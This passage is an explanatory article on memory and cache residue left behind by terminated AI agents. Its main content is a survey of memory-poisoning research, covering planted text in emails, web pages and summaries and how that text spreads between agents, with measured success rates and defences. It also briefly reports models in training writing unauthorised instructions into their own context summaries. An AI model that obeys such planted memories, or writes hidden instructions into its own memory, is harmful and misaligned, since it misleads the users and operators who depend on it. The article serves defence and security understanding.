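# What a Terminated AI Agent Leaves Behind in Vector Databases and Caches

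## What remains when an agent's process is stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, calling tools such as an email client or a database. The model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time, and each new session starts with a fresh window. Developers who want an agent to carry information about customers, past errors or unfinished work into later sessions therefore let it write to files, databases or caches outside its own process.

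Termination means stopping the agent's running process. The operating system then reclaims the process's working memory, but termination doesn't erase external stores, which are any files, databases or caches outside the process that the agent writes to and a later session can read. Any planted instructions or private data in these stores remain there after the shutdown. Residue here means such content that has outlasted a shutdown or a request to delete it.

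Harmful text in an agent's lasting storage can affect its behaviour even when the current prompt is clean. Much of the safety reasoning about agents assumes instead that they reset, so that an agent is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes this assumption. Only 27 of those works offered any mechanism for rolling stored state back.

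### The memory loop

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) describes an agent's memory as a persistent store, a function that writes to it and a function that retrieves from it. For each request, the retrieval function searches the store and puts the matching entries into the context window beside the request. The model reasons over both, calls tools, reads the results and answers. At some point the write function turns part of what happened into new entries, and the next request repeats the loop.

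A write can begin in four ways. Someone may tell the agent to save something. The operator may include a standing instruction in the system prompt to save whatever seems relevant. The agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Finally, the model may condense a long history into a summary, a process called compaction. Compaction matters most for shutdowns because, according to Dash and colleagues, the end of a session can trigger it. An orderly shutdown can therefore add entries to the store that an abrupt kill would have prevented.

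In an invented example, an online shop runs a customer-support agent with lasting memory. A ticket arrives containing a fake company notice: "refunds under 300 euros need no proof of purchase". The shop has no such rule, but the agent saves it as policy. The same week, a genuine customer, Dana Reyes, asks for a call back, and the agent saves her phone number, 555-0142. Staff notice some odd refunds and kill the agent's process. Both entries are still in the memory store when the shop starts a new instance on Monday.

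### How a new session finds an old entry

Many agents search their memory by meaning. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, defines an embedding as a fixed-length list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as vectors:

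$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the search at work. Suppose the shop's store and a new request have these (equally invented) embeddings:

- the planted refund rule: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- Dana Reyes's phone number: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
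- a new request, "I lost my receipt, can I still get my money back?": (0.8, 0.6, 0)

Each vector has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For the request and the rule, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. For the request and the phone number, it is 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36. An agent that fetches only the closest entry gets the planted rule, although the request and the rule have no words in common.

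With two entries, the agent can compare the request against both. With millions, that is too slow, so the agent uses a vector database, which stores embeddings and builds an index to quickly find the entries closest to a query. One common index design links each vector to a few neighbours and searches by following those links. Another groups the vectors into clusters and searches only the nearest clusters. Baidya explains that both designs trade a little accuracy for speed, so a search is very likely, but not guaranteed, to return the closest entries. The refund rule may therefore still be in the database even if an operator's test query doesn't return it.

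The database usually stores the source text next to the embedding because the agent passes the text to the model. A phone number in that text is therefore stored as ordinary digits.

Other agents read files instead of using similarity search. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives its Claude models a directory of memory files, with instructions to view that directory before doing anything else. The worked example is a customer-service agent whose directory includes a file of refund policies. With this design, a planted rule can reach the model without resembling the request, as long as the model opens the file.

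### What a session passes on

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows poisoned text through five memory systems, write the loop down in a form that makes the effect of termination easy to see. Call everything that happens in session $t$ its trajectory, $\tau_t$: the request $x_t$, each action the agent takes, each result it observes, and the final response. Let $M_t$ be the state of the memory after that session, with $M_0$ empty. Then

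$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where $U$ stands for whatever the memory system does when it writes, such as extracting facts, merging entries or linking notes. The next session receives

$$c_{t+1} = R(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

where $R$ is the retrieval function (Yang and colleagues use the letter $\rho$) and $c_{t+1}$ is the retrieved text that goes into the context window with the new request.

Termination discards the working copy of $\tau_t$ but leaves the memory $M_t$ unchanged. Retrieval $R$ depends only on the memory and the request, so its result is the same regardless of which process wrote the memory or whether that process is still running. If the shop's agent read the false notice in session 7, then $M_7$ contains the rule, and a new process handling session 8 retrieves exactly what the old one would have retrieved for the same request.

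What remains depends partly on when memory is written. In *MemoryDojo*, this happens once, after the session has ended, so killing the agent in the middle of session 7 would leave $M_6$, and the false notice would never reach the store. Many working agents write sooner. Anthropic's memory instructions tell the model to assume that its context might be reset at any moment and to record progress as it works. This is good advice for a long coding task, but it means a planted rule may already be in the store when the agent is killed. In either case, killing the agent does not remove entries from earlier sessions.

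Some designs explicitly separate what an agent loses from what it keeps. *Quine* (2026) describes a system, also called Quine, that runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process and lets an agent that is running out of context replace itself with a fresh instance. This clears the process's memory and the conversation but preserves the environment variables and open files, and long-lived history can stay on the filesystem. The fresh instance then rebuilds its working context selectively from what remains. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with a fresh context window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Knowledge persists between sessions in files of instructions written by the user and files of notes the model writes for itself.

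### Where the state lives

An operator who wants to know what a shutdown has cleared needs to check more than the agent's main memory store. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that one remembered item can leave derivatives in raw dialogue logs, summaries, vector indexes, shared stores and audit records. Even a single memory system can keep data in several places. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested a patched version of A-MEM, which stores memories as linked notes. The patched system's persistent state consisted of a notes file, a committed state, a vector database and an audit log.

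How much of this disappears depends on how the agent was stopped. A process kill ends the program but leaves its machine or container (a packaged program with its own private filesystem) running. A container restart starts the package again from its original image. A redeployment replaces the whole installation, usually with a new version of the agent. The table assumes that the agent runs in a container, that the model and the databases run on separate servers, and that nobody has asked for any of the data to be deleted.

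| Where state lives | Process kill | Container restart | Redeployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process memory: context, variables, anything held only in RAM | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Attention cache on the model server | Stays until the server drops it | Stays until the server drops it | Stays until the server drops it |
| Session checkpoints | Gone if in RAM; otherwise stay | Stay if on a volume or in a database | Stay if on a persistent volume or in a database |
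| Logs | Stay once written out | Stay if on a volume or in a log service | Stay if on a persistent volume or in a log service |
| Memory files | Stay | Stay if on a volume | Stay if on a persistent volume or in outside storage |
| Vector database | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Semantic and embedding caches | Stay until they expire | Stay until they expire | Stay until they expire |
| Replicas and backups | Stay | Stay | Stay |

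Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, groups them into units called Pods. According to Kubernetes' *Volumes*, files that a program writes inside its container are lost when the container crashes or stops, and the replacement starts clean. Files in a volume, a directory that Kubernetes attaches from outside the container, survive a container restart. One common type of volume, emptyDir, lasts only as long as the Pod, and Kubernetes permanently deletes its data when it removes the Pod from its machine. Persistent volumes outlive the Pod. The same memory file can therefore be lost at a restart, at a redeployment or not at all, depending on a few lines of configuration that whoever shuts the agent down may never have read.

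Checkpoints, which are saved copies of a session's state that let an agent resume after an interruption, vary in the same way. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, has some checkpointers that keep their data in RAM and lose it when the process restarts, and others that write to an SQLite file or a PostgreSQL database. LangChain recommends a persistent one for production. Each checkpoint belongs to one conversation thread, but LangGraph also has a separate store for facts and preferences that every thread can read. In the invented shop, a checkpoint would bring the false notice back into the conversation where it first appeared, while the shared store could bring it into anyone's conversation.

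Vector search can run without a server. FAISS, a widely used search library from Meta, has no built-in persistence, as Baidya points out, so its index is lost when the process stops unless the developer's code saves it. Docker's *Memory Tool*, by contrast, keeps an agent's memories in a single SQLite file. The file's default path is under the user's home directory and is partly based on the name of the agent's configuration. A new process with the same configuration name and user account would therefore open the same file by default.

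The attention cache is easy to overlook because it belongs to the model server, which is often at another company. It stores keys and values, the intermediate results a language model computes while reading a prompt, so that the server does not have to recompute them when another request starts with the same text. Lin and colleagues treat such state as a form of memory when a system stores it for reuse. They cite a finding that reusing cached state can lead to different decisions than recomputing it from the same visible text, because the cached version carries information from the context in which the model built it. The table's other caches save whole answers (semantic caches) or computed embeddings (embedding caches), and they too usually run outside the agent's process.

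A hosted service can destroy the machine an agent ran on without deleting the agent's stored memory. Amazon's AgentCore Runtime gives every session its own small virtual machine. According to AWS's *microVMs*, AWS destroys the machine and sanitises its memory when the session ends, and a later request with the same session ID gets a new environment. By default, a session ends after 15 minutes without activity or after eight hours in total. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* confirms that anything in memory or on the local disk lasts only as long as the machine, and it directs developers to a separate memory service for conversation history or learned preferences that need to last longer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) describes a newer option that preserves whatever an agent writes to a configured directory after the machine is gone.

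Redeploying an agent replaces its code but does not by itself empty its databases. On AgentCore, an update creates a new version of the agent and moves the default endpoint to it. If the new version has the same connection settings, it opens the same stores. Sessions on the old version may also still be running. On the newer of AgentCore's two platform versions, AWS starts agents from a saved snapshot of the prepared environment, and deleting an outdated snapshot can take up to eight hours because sessions already running on it continue until they end. If a shop redeploys its agent at noon to remove a bad rule, an old session could still be writing to memory that evening.

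Stopping the agent does not affect replicas, which are live second copies of a database, or backups, which are copies from an earlier date. Restoring a backup can also bring back data deleted since it was made. If the shop removes the refund rule and Dana Reyes's number on Tuesday, then restores Monday's backup after a disk failure, both come back. Lin and colleagues identify this conflict between restoring useful state and honouring a later request for erasure.

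Finally, an agent can use almost any place it can write to as memory. Lin and colleagues report experiments by Das and colleagues in which system prompts gave agents harmful goals. Some agents passed these goals on to later agents through shared files when the dedicated memory interface was switched off. An inventory that covers only what the developer labelled "memory" would miss those files.

### A rule to follow and a number to read

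Both entries in the shop's store are residue, but they cause harm in different ways, so a measure that addresses one may not address the other.

The refund rule is an example of memory poisoning, the writing of false facts or harmful instructions into an agent's lasting memory. It can do damage only if a new session retrieves it and the model acts on it, so it has no effect if the shop never runs an agent on that store again. Otherwise, the damage can repeat. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents a user as wanting invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while an agent that stores the "preference" may apply it to every later invoice. Dash and colleagues add that agents retrieve stored entries without verifying their origin, so a new session receives the false notice as if it were the shop's own policy. How often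 models act on such entries varies considerably between memory systems.

The phone number is sensitive content. Anyone who can open the database, a log file or an old backup can read it without using a model, even if the agent never runs again. Security specialists would call the first problem an integrity problem and the second a confidentiality problem, and Lin and colleagues list both integrity and confidentiality among their objectives for agent memory.

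The number can also leak through a working agent. Lin and colleagues describe tests on synthetic users in which one user's stored entries reached another because the agent searched a shared store. Partitioning the store by user, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership before the text reached the model could each prevent this. None of these would stop someone who copied the database file.

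The shop therefore has to check each fix against each entry. A filter that keeps the refund rule out of every search result makes the rule harmless while the filter works, even though the text is still on disk. Even with that filter, anyone with access to the disk can read Dana Reyes's number. Encrypting the disk protects the number from a thief who lacks the key, but the new agent still reads the decrypted database and gets the refund rule.

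## How stored poison steers a restarted agent

The false refund rule was already in the shop's store when staff killed the agent's process. It costs the shop nothing until a later session pays out money because of it, and several things have to happen first. An agent has to write the rule into memory. The memory system has to keep its meaning through any trimming and summarising. A later request has to bring it back into the context window, and the model then has to accept it and act on it. The chance of harm from one planted text is therefore a product:

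$$P(\text{harm}) = p_{\text{write}} \times p_{\text{keep}} \times p_{\text{retrieve}} \times p_{\text{act}}$$

Each factor is the chance of that step once the earlier ones have happened. If all four are 0.8, the chain succeeds about 41% of the time. A defence that lowers any one of them to 0.1 reduces this to about 5%. Researchers often publish a rate for a single step, which can mislead on its own. In one set of tests described below, the memory system returned a stored false instruction in more than 90% of related sessions for every model, but the full chain succeeded only 3% of the time for one model.

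### Getting into the store

The attackers in most of these studies have no access to the agent or its memory. They place text where the agent will read it during ordinary work, such as in a support ticket, an email or a web page, and the agent saves it to memory. Security researchers use the term indirect prompt injection for instructions to a model that are hidden in material someone else asks it to read. An attacker normally has to get the injection into the context window each time it takes effect, but has to succeed only once if the agent saves it to memory.

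Dash and colleagues, who described the four kinds of memory write, also identified nine weaknesses that let outsiders exploit them. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably tell instructions from data and loses track of where each statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give agents vague orders to save whatever seems relevant and, when used for summarising, rarely include a request for a text's source. The other five are in the surrounding software. Once the agent decides to save an entry, the software saves it without a check. Text from every source shares one context window. An outsider can trigger summarising by supplying enough text. The agent files new procedures without any inspection. Finally, an agent that refines its own procedures treats each run that finishes without an error as confirmation of every step, including a planted one.

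To measure what these weaknesses allow, they built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, and ran it on two personal-assistant agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent does a routine job, such as reading a file or handling email, on material that contains planted text. A second language model then checks the store for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it finds one. In the second session, a user makes a new request on a related subject. The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of cases with a successful write in which the agent's answer or action followed the planted instruction, so it measures use as well as retrieval.

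The average attack success rate was 50.46% and the average RSR was 41.05%, but the two agents differed widely. OpenClaw scored 34.25% and 17.40%, and Hermes scored 66.67% and 64.70%. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the products gives a full-chain success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and about 43% for Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and starts summarising its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues describe it, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

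The shop's refund rule is a false fact that looks like ordinary company knowledge and contains no command. The two agents differed most on this class of attack, which OpenClaw stored in 8.33% of cases and Hermes in 64.50%. The best of four existing injection detectors caught 84.44% of the attacks that contained recognisable commands or other tell-tale patterns, but only 42.50% of those that read like legitimate content. Retraining three of the detectors on memory poisoning helped little. A sentence about refund policy looks the same whether the shop's manager or a stranger wrote it, so a filter that checks only the text has little evidence to separate them. Dash and colleagues therefore recommend checks when the agent writes to memory, using a narrow list of what it may save and a record of where each entry came from. In the shop, a rule that only staff accounts can create policy entries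 would have kept the false notice out.

MPBench's email, Slack and web cases put the planted text in a labelled block, with a warning that it was untrusted external data. Real emails carry no such label, so the measured write rates for those channels may be too low.

The choice of model matters as well. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory then lies dormant until a relevant conversation. They tested 700 pairs, each made up of a false memory and a document from one of 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, or how the assistant should converse. In the other 200 it concerned actions, such as where to send files. The table gives the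 results when the model itself decides what to save. The last two columns cover only later sessions on a related subject in which the false memory had reached the context window.

| Model | Stored: preferences | Stored: actions | Followed: preferences | Followed: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
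| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

The write rates of 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi K2.6 are for a text that an automated search refined over many rounds. A cruder attack, a fake user review at the end of the document, got its false preference into GPT-5.5's memory only 4.2% of the time. The write rate also depends on the software around the model. When a separate program monitored the conversation and selected what to save, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 75.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 13.6%.

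Pulipaka and colleagues also tested instructions that tell the assistant not to form memories from outside text. An automatically refined version cut the share of false preferences stored to 1.2% on GPT-5.5 and 6.2% on Kimi K2.6. When the attack search had access to the defended prompt and could adapt to it, those rates rose to 15.2% and 64.6%. Wrapping outside text in warning tags kept the rate below 5% on both models even against the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 67.4% of the false preferences. An operator who relies on such a prompt therefore has to test it on each model they use.

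### Surviving truncation and summaries

Some agents keep a rolling window of recent text in memory and drop the oldest part when the window is full, so an ordinary injection disappears after enough new work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, designed an attack to survive this. They ran agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash through three rounds of tasks that led to a poisoned web page, then through 20 rounds of unrelated tasks. The ordinary injections used for comparison fell out of the window. Theirs remained in every round because it sent the agent back to the attacker's page each time, and each visit added a fresh copy to the window.

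Despite the 100% retention rate, this kind of survival requires the page to stay online and the agent to be allowed to fetch it, so blocking one address breaks the cycle. Killing the process also ends it, unless the agent has saved its context window to a persistent checkpoint.

Planted text is less likely to survive summarising than truncation. In *Zombie Agents*, the attack succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the agent stored its history word for word, about 12% when it stored written reflections, and between 3% and 15% when it stored distilled lessons. A short note about what worked tends to leave out long, insistent instructions. But an agent may handle hundreds of requests a week, and at that volume even a 3% success rate means the attack will regularly work.

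*MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why many earlier attacks fail against memory systems that extract facts. These systems discard whatever seems unimportant, split unrelated statements into separate entries, and then reword what remains. An attack that depends on a particular trigger phrase in a later request loses either the phrase or its link to the harmful content. The paper's own attack ties the two together in a form that extraction tends to keep, and it reached success rates of up to 95%. Summaries therefore protect much less against attackers who have planned for them than against careless ones.

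Poison can also enter memory through the summarising step. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in October 2025 in *When AI Remembers Too Much*. The demonstration used Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents that can remember earlier sessions. When a session closes or times out, a language model summarises it, and the service inserts the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. Developers can set the service to keep summaries for up to 365 days.

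Unit 42 built a travel-booking chatbot and had a test user ask it to read a web page about national parks. The page contained hidden text aimed at the summariser rather than the conversation, so the chatbot's reply looked normal. When the session ended, the summariser mistook the hidden text for part of its own instructions and put the attacker's orders into the summary. In the scenario, the user came back several days later to book a trip, and the chatbot made the booking correctly but also sent its details to a server the attacker controlled. Because the orders entered the summary when the session ended, closing a suspicious conversation in the normal way would have completed the attack.

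Unit 42 ran its demonstration with Bedrock's Guardrails off and described one example attack without giving a success rate. Amazon replied that Guardrails protect effectively against this kind of attack when set to screen for prompt attacks. Unit 42 agreed that Bedrock's built-in protections can mitigate the specific attack it showed.

A harmful line in a summary can come from the model itself as well as from an outsider. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into context summaries, which stand in for a long history.

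### Reaching a later request

A stored entry affects only the sessions that load it. In the invented shop, the request about a lost receipt brings up the refund rule, but a question about delivery times probably would not. Pulipaka and colleagues measured this by adding false memories to a store of genuine ones and letting a separate model select the relevant ones. That model returned the false preference in 90–95% of sessions on a related subject, depending on the model under test, but in only 3–8% of sessions on unrelated subjects. It returned false action rules in 94–98% of related sessions and 13–18% of unrelated ones.

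So retrieval by relevance confines most poison to its own subject, but how well it does so depends mainly on the design of the memory. Some agents, including Hermes and Bedrock Agents, load the same file or summary into every session without testing its relevance. An attacker can also word an entry so that it matches many kinds of request. *Zombie Agents* used a memory database of 3,000 entries and exposed the agent to the poisoned page over 300 rounds. The agent stored about 240 copies of the attack text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When it fetched the 50 entries closest to an unrelated request, about 23 were the attacker's. Few real agents would visit the same hostile page 300 times, so this result shows the effect of heavy contamination more than that of a single visit.

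Yang and colleagues' *MemoryDojo* comes closer to ordinary use. It plants text in the result of one tool call, and the agent then carries on with other tasks. Of the benchmark's 155 sequences of sessions, 93 draw all their tasks from one field (office work, travel, banking or Slack messaging), 31 mix the four fields, and 31 add a long history of harmless conversations beforehand. The table shows the single-field results for GPT-5.6-Luna when the planted text came in the first session. "Tuned" text is text that another model repeatedly revised against the memory system being tested.

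| Memory system | Text stored | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected at least once | Later tasks affected, tuned text | Sequences affected, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
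| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Four of the five systems stored at least a trace of the text almost every time, so the differences between them arise after storage. Graphiti, which links facts in a graph, stored the text about as often as A-MEM but returned it in about a third of later sessions. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti's record of the session contained the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only short facts that left the text out. An operator who tested that store with a few queries would have missed the text.

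A fuller memory also dilutes poison, because more entries compete for the same space in the context window. When the sequences began with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, retrieval of the planted text on Letta fell from 55.7% of later sessions to 7.9%, and the text affected no later tasks. On Memora, it still affected 45.2% of sequences at least once. Dilution therefore lowers the risk in any given session but does not guarantee that the next one will be safe.

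### From retrieval to action

The model doesn't always act on the poisoned text it retrieves. In *MemoryDojo*, the untuned text changed the agent's behaviour in about a quarter of the sessions that retrieved it on four of the systems, and in 14% on Mem0. On Letta, tuning the text raised this share to 64% while retrieval rose only slightly, so most of the attacker's gain there came from wording that the model was more likely to follow.

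Pulipaka and colleagues found higher rates. Once a false action rule had reached the context of a related task, the agents followed it in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. They explain that such a memory looks like useful background, so the model can apply it and still appear to do what the user asked. The refund rule fits this description because an agent that approves Monday's refund without a receipt is trying to help and following what it treats as shop policy. For the whole chain on related subjects, with a separate model selecting the memories, they report success in 41.0–73.9% of cases for preferences and 3.0–66.0% for actions. For unrelated subjects, the success rate was at most 5%.

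How well a model resists storing false rules does not predict how well it resists following them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false action rules, yet it followed 60% of those that the researchers placed in its context. If an operator replaces the model behind an agent but keeps its memory, a new model that is careful about what it stores gives little protection against entries that a less careful predecessor already saved.

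Stored poison can affect most tasks in a few sequences or occasional tasks in many. On Letta, the untuned text affected 15.3% of later tasks and 16.7% of sequences. If each later task had carried an independent risk of 15.3%, more than twice as many sequences would have been affected. The harm must therefore have been concentrated in a few sequences, where it affected most of the tasks. Letta loads a core memory into every session, so a text that gets into that memory affects nearly every task, while one that doesn't has little effect. A-MEM, which searches its notes afresh for each task, spread a similar amount of harm over many more sequences. A short test after a restart would be more likely to expose a poisoned agent with memory like Letta's, which fails repeatedly, than one with memory like A-MEM's, whose occasional failures the test could easily miss.

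In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the whole chain with one email. Their system, MemGhost, trains a language model on a stand-in agent to write the email, so the attacker needs no contact with the real one. The researchers delivered each email through a working mail server, among harmless messages. The agent then checked the inbox, either at the user's request or as a scheduled background job. Later, in a new session with no email in context, a user asked an ordinary question that the false memory could affect. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, said nothing that would alert the user, and gave a poisoned response in the later session.

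In 56 cases that the system had not trained on, the attack succeeded during background jobs 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the inbox check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0, which searches a vector database, the background attack still succeeded 85.7% of the time. In all of these successful attacks, the false entry would have stayed in memory even if the user had deleted the email after the first session or restarted the agent.

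These rates are much higher than MPBench's on the same agent, for at least two reasons. MemGhost's training rewarded emails that got their content into the files OpenClaw loads in every session, and penalised those that got it only into storage the agent has to search. The cases also favoured the attacker, because the researchers kept only the 108 of 200 in which a false memory, inserted directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, produced the harmful response. The 87.5% therefore measures how often one email can plant a memory of a kind already known to work on that model, not how often any false memory does harm.

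Existing defences did poorly. A detector that scanned incoming emails missed 91.6% of the attacks. A monitor that reviewed the agent's whole record of actions missed 93.5% on OpenClaw, though only 40.4% on the Claude Code SDK. Having the user ask the agent to state what it had checked and done was simpler and worked better, cutting full success on OpenClaw from 75.0% to 1.8%. Most of that drop came from the agent telling the user about the false memory, which the user could then delete. The agent still stored it in 67.9% of cases. On the Claude Code SDK, about a fifth of the attacks still went through unreported. The measure also needs a user who reads the answer, and a background job often has none.

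Checking an agent's actions can prevent harm even when nobody has recognised the poison. Unit 42 recommends limiting the web addresses an agent can reach, which would have stopped its own attack at the last step, and *Zombie Agents* calls for policy checks on any tool call that retrieved memory has influenced. The shop could make its payment tool refuse every refund without a valid receipt number. The agent might still repeat the false rule to customers, but it could not pay those refunds. When the advice itself is the harm, as with a biased product recommendation, there is no tool call to block.

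### How residue renews itself

An agent that acts on a poisoned entry usually saves a record of what it did. Suppose the restarted shop agent retrieves the refund rule on Monday, pays out 250 euros without a receipt and saves a note: "Customer had no receipt, refund approved under the 300-euro rule." The memory store now holds the rule in both the attacker's notice and the agent's record of its own experience. If staff find and delete the notice on Tuesday, the note remains, and the agent may retrieve it the next time a customer asks about a lost receipt.

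In the notation of the memory loop, the retrieved text $c_{t+1}$ influences the agent's actions, the actions become part of the trajectory $\tau_{t+1}$, and the memory system writes from that trajectory:

$$M_t \rightarrow c_{t+1} \rightarrow \tau_{t+1} \rightarrow M_{t+1}$$

Each time the loop repeats, the poison can re-enter the store in new words, with a new date and a source that looks more trustworthy.

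For each later session that retrieved poison, *MemoryDojo* records whether the poison came from the original entry, from an entry that a later session had written or altered, or from both. With untuned text, entries written or altered later supplied some or all of the poison in 18% of these sessions on Graphiti and 40% on A-MEM, with the other systems in between. With tuned text, the range was 37% to 63%. The benchmark doesn't send retrieved text to the memory system, so these copies came from what the agent did and said in later sessions. An agent that saves its whole context, including retrieved entries, would probably make more copies.

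The original entry also appeared in most of these sessions, and at most 17.5% of them contained poison from later entries alone. That figure understates the problem for an operator who cleans up by deleting the original, because the later entries that appeared alongside it would remain. Yang and colleagues suggest that several agreeing entries may also make the instruction look like an established requirement, which would fit their finding that the tuned text spread more and worked more often.

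An agent can also renew stored poison by turning finished tasks into reusable procedures. Hermes can save the steps of a task as a skill and revise the skill after each use. According to Dash and colleagues, a planted step that causes no error counts as tested, and later steps may come to depend on it. Removing it then means repairing a working procedure, which takes more work than deleting a sentence. On Hermes, 58.33% of attempts to plant such a step succeeded, and 61.67% of the poisoned skills affected a later session.

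Stored poison renews only when the agent uses it, so one benefit of a shutdown is that the number of copies stops growing. Restarting the agent before cleaning the store lets the number grow again.

### Spread through a shared store

Because retrieval does not depend on who wrote an entry, poison can pass between agents that share a store. Text that agent A picked up from a bad web page can enter agent B's context even though B never opened the page. Stopping A does not protect B, and an investigator who searches B's inputs for the source of its behaviour will find nothing wrong with them.

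Wang and colleagues say this arrangement is becoming common. Shared workplace assistants follow the conversation in a chat channel and keep one memory for everyone in it. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Tag, in which one agent serves all members of a Slack channel. A message from any member, or from anyone who has taken over a member's account, can influence the agent's answers to the rest. They see similar designs in hospitals, where an assistant's summary of one consultation goes into records that other clinicians use later. A shared cache of past answers can pass on a poisoned reply in the same way.

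Agents can also share memory unintentionally. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported on the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents in small virtual machines. By default, the toolkit creates an access role for each new agent, with permissions that cover the whole AWS account. According to *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, a summary by the security vendor SecureW2, any agent with this role could read and poison the memory of every other agent in the account. AWS responded that nobody should use the automatically created roles in production. A team that kept the role when it moved its prototype into production would leave its agents' memories open to one another, even though the agents ran in separate virtual machines.

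How far poison spreads also depends on how different the agents' jobs are. *MemoryDojo* used one agent for all its tasks, but its mixed sequences, in which office, travel, banking and messaging tasks shared one memory, give some indication of this. Poison aimed at one field affected tasks in other fields on four of the five memory systems, though less often than tasks in its own field. The models retrieved the poison less often in other fields and, more importantly, were less likely to follow it when they did. A false refund rule would therefore probably do more damage in a second customer-support agent than in an agent that writes the shop's product descriptions.

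Separating the stores by user or by agent stops this kind of spread. Unit 42 gave each user of its travel chatbot a separate memory, and the attack affected only the user who had supplied the hostile link. Developers often give agents a common store so that they can learn from one another, and separation removes that benefit. A compromise is to let agents share only entries that a person has approved.

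### Attempts seen in use

In the results so far, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried their attack by hand on the public web versions of three assistants. The false memory entered the store in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. They chose these attempts from attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the counts confirm that commercial assistants are vulnerable but do not measure how often attacks succeed in general.

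In February, Microsoft (2026) published the clearest record of outsiders trying this on real users. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, designed to plant promotional entries in an assistant's memory. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some of the prompts were designed to store whole paragraphs of advertising.

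The companies were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Several prompts concerned health or financial services, where a slanted recommendation could do serious harm. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add these buttons to websites. Their makers advertise the tools as a way to build a presence in AI memory. An attacker therefore needs no expertise and much less ingenuity than the laboratory attacks required.

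This is evidence only of attempts, because Microsoft counted prompts rather than poisoned memories or biased answers. It reported that the effect varied between assistants and over time. It had also added protections to its own Copilot assistant, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Those protections act on new requests, so an entry saved before they were added stays in the user's saved memories. Microsoft advises people to check those memories and delete any they do not recognise.

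## What deletion does inside a vector database

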